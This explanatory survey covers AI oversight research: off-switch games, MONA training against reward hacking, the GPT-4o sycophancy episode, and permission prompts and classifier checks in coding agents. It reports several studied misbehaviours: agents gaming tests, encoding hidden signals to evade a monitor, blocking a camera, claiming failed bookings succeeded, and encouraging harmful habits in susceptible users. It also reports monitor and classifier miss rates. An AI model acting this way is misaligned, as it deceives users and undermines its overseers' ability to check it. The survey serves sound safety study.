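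*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the original result: the game happens once, the person is rational, and answers are free. It finds that small changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that doesn't defer. It also describes a weaker form of deference that may still prevent the most catastrophic outcomes. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that a person's answers will reveal what the person wants.

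Other follow-up work narrows the claim. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the agent never disables its switch when the person is fully rational, and that when the person is less rational, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who can't tell apart two options of nearly equal value. But uncertainty isn't always enough. The agent is uncertain about the drafts too, yet it shouldn't ask an owner who is wrong 30% of the time.

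Even a perfectly rational person can give a bad answer if the agent knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an agent that deletes files. The owner's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent has code written for one of them. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
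|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The owner knows only which version the computer runs, and the agent knows only which version the code is for. If the agent always asks, the owner's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code.

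If the agent could include the code's version in its question, the owner would always decide correctly and the average would be +2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial improvements have less predictable effects. Giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can mean that the best strategy involves less asking. *Human Control* (2023) likewise needs strong conditions to prove that such an agent shuts down when it should, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

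An approval request should include enough detail for the user to judge the specific action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. For example, "Delete the duplicates?" is a poor question if the owner can't see that one of the files changed an hour ago.

An agent may also decide that asking is pointless. In the warehouse example of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a robot arm has information that a planned grasp is hazardous, but the operator can't detect the hazard. The robot predicts that the operator wouldn't correct it even if it asked, so it carries out the grasp without asking. This failure occurs when the robot and operator consider only the current round, and they avoid it if they can credibly coordinate. In *The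 Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer to humans when several agents interact. Competition could undermine deference, because an agent that waits for approval may lose out to one that doesn't.

### Approval during training

The off-switch game is a calculation about a single decision. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a related idea on agents that take several steps. They designed the method to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. They were most concerned with multi-step hacks, in which an early step may look harmless but makes a later trick possible.

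In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in situation s_t that maximises

$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\right],$$

where r is the reward and γ is a discount of at most 1 on later rewards. If a trick pays off at step 10, training also reinforces the steps that prepared it. MONA drops the sum and adds an approval score r^A from an overseer:

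$$r(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a).$$

The overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, because each step earns approval for its expected usefulness. But it has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps make sense only because of a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

MONA uses approval during training, and the finished agent may then act without asking anybody, unlike an agent that must ask its owner before each deletion. In the experiments, a language model or a formula rather than a person scored the individual steps. The results therefore support step-by-step approval as a training signal, but they don't measure how well people give that approval.

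### Easy tests and biased loan summaries

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, had to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. A fixed copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended on the share of tests it passed, with a penalty for length. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also affected how the model learned to write tests.

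With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to make the tests too easy. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with the same already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned a lower reward during training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve much. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents learn to make tests too easy in normal training.

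In another experiment, the agent summarised an artificial loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

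The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than that without naming a nationality, by conveying the information through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 left after annual expenses as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English applicant as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this agent's score fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

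The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never raised an alarm in either case. Penalising such mentions doesn't seem to have caused the hidden signal. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, the agent still hid the information, probably because its earlier training had taught it not to mention nationality.

### An agent that blocks the camera

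The third environment, Camera Dropbox, lets the agent interfere with the observations. It is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, for a reward of 1. The camera ends the run when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, for a reward of 2. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01.

Suppose pushing one box in takes 5 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing both in takes 12. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to block the camera, because the total reward is 1.88 rather than 0.95. In this experiment, MONA's approval score was the reward that an agent intending to push in only one box could expect from the position after each move. A move towards the hole leaves 4 steps and scores 0.96. If a move towards the camera leaves 9 steps, it scores 0.91. Both moves carry the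 same immediate penalty of 0.01, so MONA trains the agent to move towards the hole. The overseer never has to recognise that moving towards the camera is part of a trick.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures for neural networks trained on this task, taken from the original researchers' published data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera and scored twice in 0% of runs and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also removed this behavior from an agent that had previously learned to block the camera every time.

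The source of the approval was critical. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues approved each summary according to the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the other model to the rewarded decision. An overseer who scores steps by their measured results can therefore bring back the hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. For the shared drive, the overseer would judge whether a deletion looks sensible before it happens, and not reward the agent afterwards for how tidy the drive appears.

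### What MONA gives up

MONA agents had lower measured rewards in these experiments because the other agents gained extra reward by cheating. The designers built tasks in which that extra reward was undesirable, which makes MONA appear to have almost no drawbacks. When an unfamiliar strategy is good, MONA may prevent the agent from learning it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move at first looked like a mistake to top players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

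They also state several other limits:

- MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.
- The agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is, so it may learn to influence the overseer.
- Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. Permanently deleting a whole drive is one step, so MONA offers little protection against it.
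- An agent may stumble on a hack or pursue one for reasons that its training didn't create, because MONA removes an incentive and doesn't rule out the behaviour.

In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA didn't recommend it for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They expected MONA to become more useful once agents could find strategies that people don't understand.

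### MONA as a controller with a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that optimises rewards over a longer stretch, set by M, and adds approval at the end:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right] + r^A(s_{t+M+1},a_{t+M+1}).$$

This formula has the same form as the total cost in model predictive control, with rewards instead of stage costs and approval instead of the terminal cost. MONA then resembles a controller with a very short planning horizon and a terminal cost that comes from a person. Farquhar and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is an interpretation of their formula.

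The comparison helps explain why such a short horizon can work. The tank's controller does nothing if it looks only one step ahead and has no terminal cost. With a terminal cost of about 0.81x², it removes 62% of the error at each step, just as a controller with an unlimited horizon would. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for MONA. If approval measures the true future value of each step, optimising one step at a time gives the best possible policy. If it instead measures the value an expert would achieve after that step, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

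Poor approval has the effect we would expect from a poor terminal cost. In Camera Dropbox, when the approval score was missing or very noisy, agents with short horizons often failed at the task and needed longer horizons to succeed. But longer horizons also made them more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the horizon could be longer before agents began to block it.

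The tank controller and MONA differ in how a longer horizon affects safety. Engineers often lengthen the horizon to make the tank controller stable, because they trust the cost formula and the level sensor. If the controller could earn a perfect score by covering the sensor, a longer horizon would help it find that trick. Engineers can also use the safe-step condition to check a terminal cost before using it, but approval has no equivalent condition. Finally, a tank controller replans while it runs, whereas MONA shapes habits during training that the agent may later apply without fresh approval.

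The exact approval score in Camera Dropbox came from an agent that already knew how to do the task. Heath replaced that score with one learned from examples, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. The best run still showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so longer training could improve performance or bring the hacking back.

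## The 2025 GPT-4o update and training on user approval

The overseers in the MONA experiments were formulas and language models. Chatbot companies also train on approval from ordinary users, who rate an answer right after it has affected them. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

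### What OpenAI changed and what its checks missed

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

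In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training favours it.

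Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so it was a poor check on whether that signal was misleading.

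OpenAI established what it had changed, how the model behaved and which tests it lacked, but it was less sure of the cause. In its April post, it stated without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this had made the model insincere. In its May post, it gave an "early assessment" that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports a test with only the ratings removed, so how much they contributed is unknown.

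### Meta's trial with heart reactions

A trial at Meta gives better evidence that users' reactions can change a model in this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on one reward, the predicted chance that a user would put a heart on the answer. They assigned real users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

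| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million answers (approximate) | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The models trained on hearts therefore became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. When hearts were given the highest weight, the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

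### Preferences that an agent can change

The models in Meta's trial learned to create moments when people give hearts. An agent that targets a person's latest reaction might also change what the person wants, because it can score by persuading them to like what it does.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a framework for this. It describes the situation at step t by a state of the world, s, and a state of the person, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action a can affect both:

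$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

The reward R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is how a person in state θ rates what happened at that step. Because the same event can get different ratings from the same person at different times, the designer has to choose which ratings count over the H steps of a task:

$$U_{\text{first}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0},\qquad U_{\text{current}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t},\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}.$$

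Suppose the shared-drive agent has two options each week. With option A it goes through the old files together with the owner, who always rates this at 1. With option B it deletes old files by itself and sends a cheerful summary. By the owner's first preferences, B is worth −1. But one week of B is enough to persuade the owner, who from then on rates it at 3. Over four weeks, the totals are:

| Preferences that count | A every week | B every week | The agent chooses |
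|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −4 | A |
| Current | 4 | −1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 8 | B |
| Final | 4 | 12 | B |

Using the owner's final preferences gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate, because the owner's original objection no longer matters once the agent has persuaded them to drop it. The agent would choose B even for a single week, since the persuaded owner would look back on that week and rate it at 3. Carroll and colleagues place ordinary training on human feedback roughly in this class, because people judge an answer after reading it. Thumbs-up ratings fit too, since users also give them after reading. However, OpenAI's posts don't show that GPT-4o changed anyone's preferences, because people who already enjoyed agreement would have given the same ratings.

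With current preferences, the agent accepts a bad rating in the first week to get better ones later, but only if it plans far enough ahead. A has the higher total over one week (1 to −1), the options tie at 2 over two weeks, and B has the higher total over three weeks (5 to 3). A short planning horizon would therefore prevent the persuasion here, but it can encourage other kinds. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses trust later, so a recommender system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

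Freezing the owner's first preferences prevents good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the owner learns that the company keeps complete backups and therefore now rates B at 3. The agent would stick to A, and might try to stop the owner from changing the rule. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. If someone had misled the owner before the agent recorded the "first" preferences, the agent would preserve the result of that deception.

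An agent that always serves a person's initial preferences can still influence that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

An agent that replans can use a fourth rule, which is to plan as if the owner's present preferences will never change, carry out one step, then ask again and make a new plan. This amounts to re-anchoring at every step, and Carroll and colleagues describe it in an appendix. In the drive example, the agent has no reason to persuade the owner, because it values B at −1 in every plan. If the owner learns about the backups, the agent takes that into account in its next plan. One fault of the rule is that the agent would preserve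 the views of an owner whom somebody else had misled. Another is that it would encourage the would-be poet, stop once he was unhappy, and start again if his ambition returned, much like the simulated vehicle that kept changing sides.

The ratings −1 and 3 could describe an owner whom the summaries misled or one who had learned about the backups. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two mathematically identical stories. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, it nudges a tired woman to exercise. No rule based only on the ratings can permit one and forbid the other. They compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, this rule permits A and forbids B, but in many situations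 it permits only doing nothing.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user ratings can produce manipulation. Such an experiment would be unethical with real people, so other language models played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, they collected its conversations with the simulated users and retrained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings.

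Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, the model learned to encourage it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave bad ratings when it mentioned one.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree even with extreme views.

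In these runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first test with only 2% of users susceptible and the rest preferring good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement raises their ratings by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 1. A model that encourages everybody changes its average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while one that encourages only the susceptible users gains 0.02. Training therefore rewards the model for telling the two groups apart, even though so few users are susceptible. The resulting harm does not show up in averages, so after training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no differently than before on standard tests for sycophancy and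 toxicity.

Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. These models are small by today's standards, and the results depend on how realistically a language model can imitate a susceptible person. They show that user approval can create an incentive for harmful behaviour and that models can learn this behaviour in training, but not how often real users would reward it.

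### Feedback while the model is working

A model can also learn to satisfy a faulty judge without retraining, because each round of feedback becomes part of its input. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one copy of a language model edit college application essays while another copy scored them and suggested improvements. They ran five rounds on each of 23 essays, with four different amounts of shared history. Three people then scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the other versions of that essay.

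With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. People and the judge agreed that the essays kept improving only in grammar and punctuation. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw a single essay without the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different amounts of history. The shared history therefore contributed more to the gap than the use of a language model as judge. For the shared-drive agent, this favours having a separate copy that hasn't seen the conversation check the finished work.

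GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores were still rising at the end. That suggested that better models might outgrow the problem, but studies from 2026 still find it:

- *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which some of the test cases were wrong. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy the wrong tests. Training on such faulty feedback helped only in part.
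- In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played text games that contained opportunities to cheat. Most cheated more as the games became harder, and telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating without ending it. When a model kept its memory from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that improved its own instructions with the help of a judge. It scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases by exploiting the evaluation, but 68.1% in a clean environment without tools.

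### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer evidence supports OpenAI's suspicion that user approval can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

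The effect varies with who gives the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. In the first, paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the second, which was designed to capture diverse values and drew on annotators in five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. But when users of a public website rated answers to mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points. Of the three groups, these users are the most similar to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

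Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a description of the user just before the user's message. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, whereas a long piece of unrelated text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had lacked evidence that memory has a broad effect, and this result suggests that it can have one.

Most sycophancy, however, probably starts before models are trained on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Evidence about the earliest stage is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy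 Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the finding didn't hold for OpenAI's models.

The models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed collections of preferences, not from ongoing user ratings. The results therefore don't rule out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, but they do mean that removing such ratings from training would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

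### Delayed ratings and outside judges

One proposed remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the person knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the assistant can see which products have it. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what the customer would buy and whether it met the need. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so a false promise no longer earns a good rating.

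Language models supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

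The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a short trial based on them would have missed the difference. Simulation also avoids the long wait for real outcomes, which would delay every correction.

Delaying the rating works here because each participant had a fixed need and the assistant could only mislead them about the facts. Delay wouldn't help if the assistant changed what they wanted. In the drive example, the persuaded owner still rates B at 3 a month later, so a delayed rating also relies on final preferences. OpenAI promised in its April post to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it reported no result in either post.

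Outside judges have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about failed bookings. Adding conventional safety data had little effect in the first task, even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved scores on standard safety tests.

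An outside judge's instructions can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose scoring rules stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rules that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

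### Limited optimisation and a fixed request

Meta's trial tested limiting optimisation by giving hearts a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3. At the lower weight, the model lost much less helpfulness and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of answers containing "bye" still almost tripled. They suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, but they had not tried this.

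An agent trained with a short horizon like MONA's still has an incentive to influence the person who approves the current step. In two of Williams and colleagues' four tasks, the model gave only a single answer, and it learned harmful behaviour in both.

Holding the original request fixed is the least tested of these remedies. Carroll and colleagues analyse it only in theory, where it leads to lock-in. Fixing a plan before the agent reads untrusted text addresses a different problem, false instructions from strangers. Here the new instruction comes from the owner, but the agent may have caused it. A compromise for the shared drive would be to keep the original request on record and let the owner change it at any time, but never let the agent suggest the change. The owner would see the old request and the list of affected files, without the agent's upbeat summary. This might prevent some persuasion,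 but the owner's view of option B would still depend partly on what the agent had reported in earlier weeks.

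## Permission prompts in coding agents

Developers can change a request to a coding agent at any time, but they first have to notice that it needs changing. Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, give them regular chances to notice by stopping to ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Each *permission prompt* lets the developer briefly check the agent's next step against what they want now, and a busy developer may answer hundreds in a day.

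### What the modes check

Users who find the prompts tiresome can choose another mode. The agent reads the result of every command in every mode, so changing modes affects goal feedback but not state feedback.

| Mode | Who checks an action | When the agent gets fresh goal feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user | At almost every step |
| Approve a plan | The user, once, before the work starts | At the start, then only if the user interrupts or the agent asks |
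| Auto mode | A classifier | If the user interrupts, the agent asks, or the classifier keeps blocking it |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody | If the user interrupts or the agent asks |

Approving a plan commits the agent to what the user wanted when they approved it. In the shared drive case, the user would have approved the plan before the auditor's request.

Auto mode checks every risky action with a classifier, a second language model that compares the action with what the user has already written. This can keep the agent within existing instructions, but it doesn't fully re-anchor the agent because it can't obtain new instructions from the user.

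Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Its main argument was that people had largely stopped reading permission prompts.

### How often users refuse

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is short, written in ordinary language, and easy to change because Claude hasn't acted on it yet. Some users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

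The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence of carelessness. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

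Researchers call this *approval fatigue*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, and Anthropic identify it as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down on purpose.

Fatigue also makes past approvals hard to interpret. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let a user approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit or a need to keep working, and don't show that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

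Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show the code the user is approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs, because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence.

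### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same span, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

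Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of interest. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, much as some controllers replan only when the system has strayed far from the plan. Another possible explanation is that prompts were the default and new users had not changed their settings. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption also comes after the agent has acted, so it can't save a file the agent has permanently deleted.

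Only 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample changed the requirements mid-task, as in the auditor's case. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrected a mistake. Most interruptions therefore seem to concern how Claude does the work rather than its purpose.

Claude also stops on its own to ask the user for input. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. This suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but Anthropic concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories.

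### People and a classifier on the same commands

To compare auto mode with manual review, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

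The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so a system that used both would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own to protect, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those who approved actions one by one let through 40% of the actions that exceeded the agent's task. But each of them faced seven such actions, and people who keep finding problems may look harder for more.

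That study also tested whether people can avoid the prompts by writing rules beforehand. Such rules, like any fixed plan, cover only what the people writing them foresaw. In the study's first randomised sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each step. Only 16 people were in the rule-writing group, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

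If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with a model of a tiring reviewer, in which it is safest to ask about only some actions. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's catch rates, suppose a session has 200 actions, one of them dangerous, and the user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about all 200, the chance of catching the dangerous one is about 8%. If it asks only about the ten that look riskiest, and these include the dangerous one nine times out of ten, the chance rises to 15%. Both chances are low, so reducing the number of prompts won't fix the problem by itself.

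### How the classifier reads consent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checking process. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, because the user can review such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
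2. If the filter blocks an action, the same model considers it again, this time with written reasoning.
3. If the second answer is also to block, Claude receives the refusal with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path.
4. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops Claude and asks the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes file contents and web pages because they may contain planted instructions. This resembles CaMeL's separation of the planner from untrusted text. However, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job or invented it.

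Anthropic published error rates for an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is *overeager* if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The second stage reduces false alarms from 85 per thousand actions to four, but nearly triples the rate of missed overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

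In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The shared-drive agent could fail in the same way if "clear the duplicates" were interpreted as permission to empty the trash folder too.

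An independent test found much higher miss rates. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on recorded actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, then repeated the test with the authorised scope stated explicitly.

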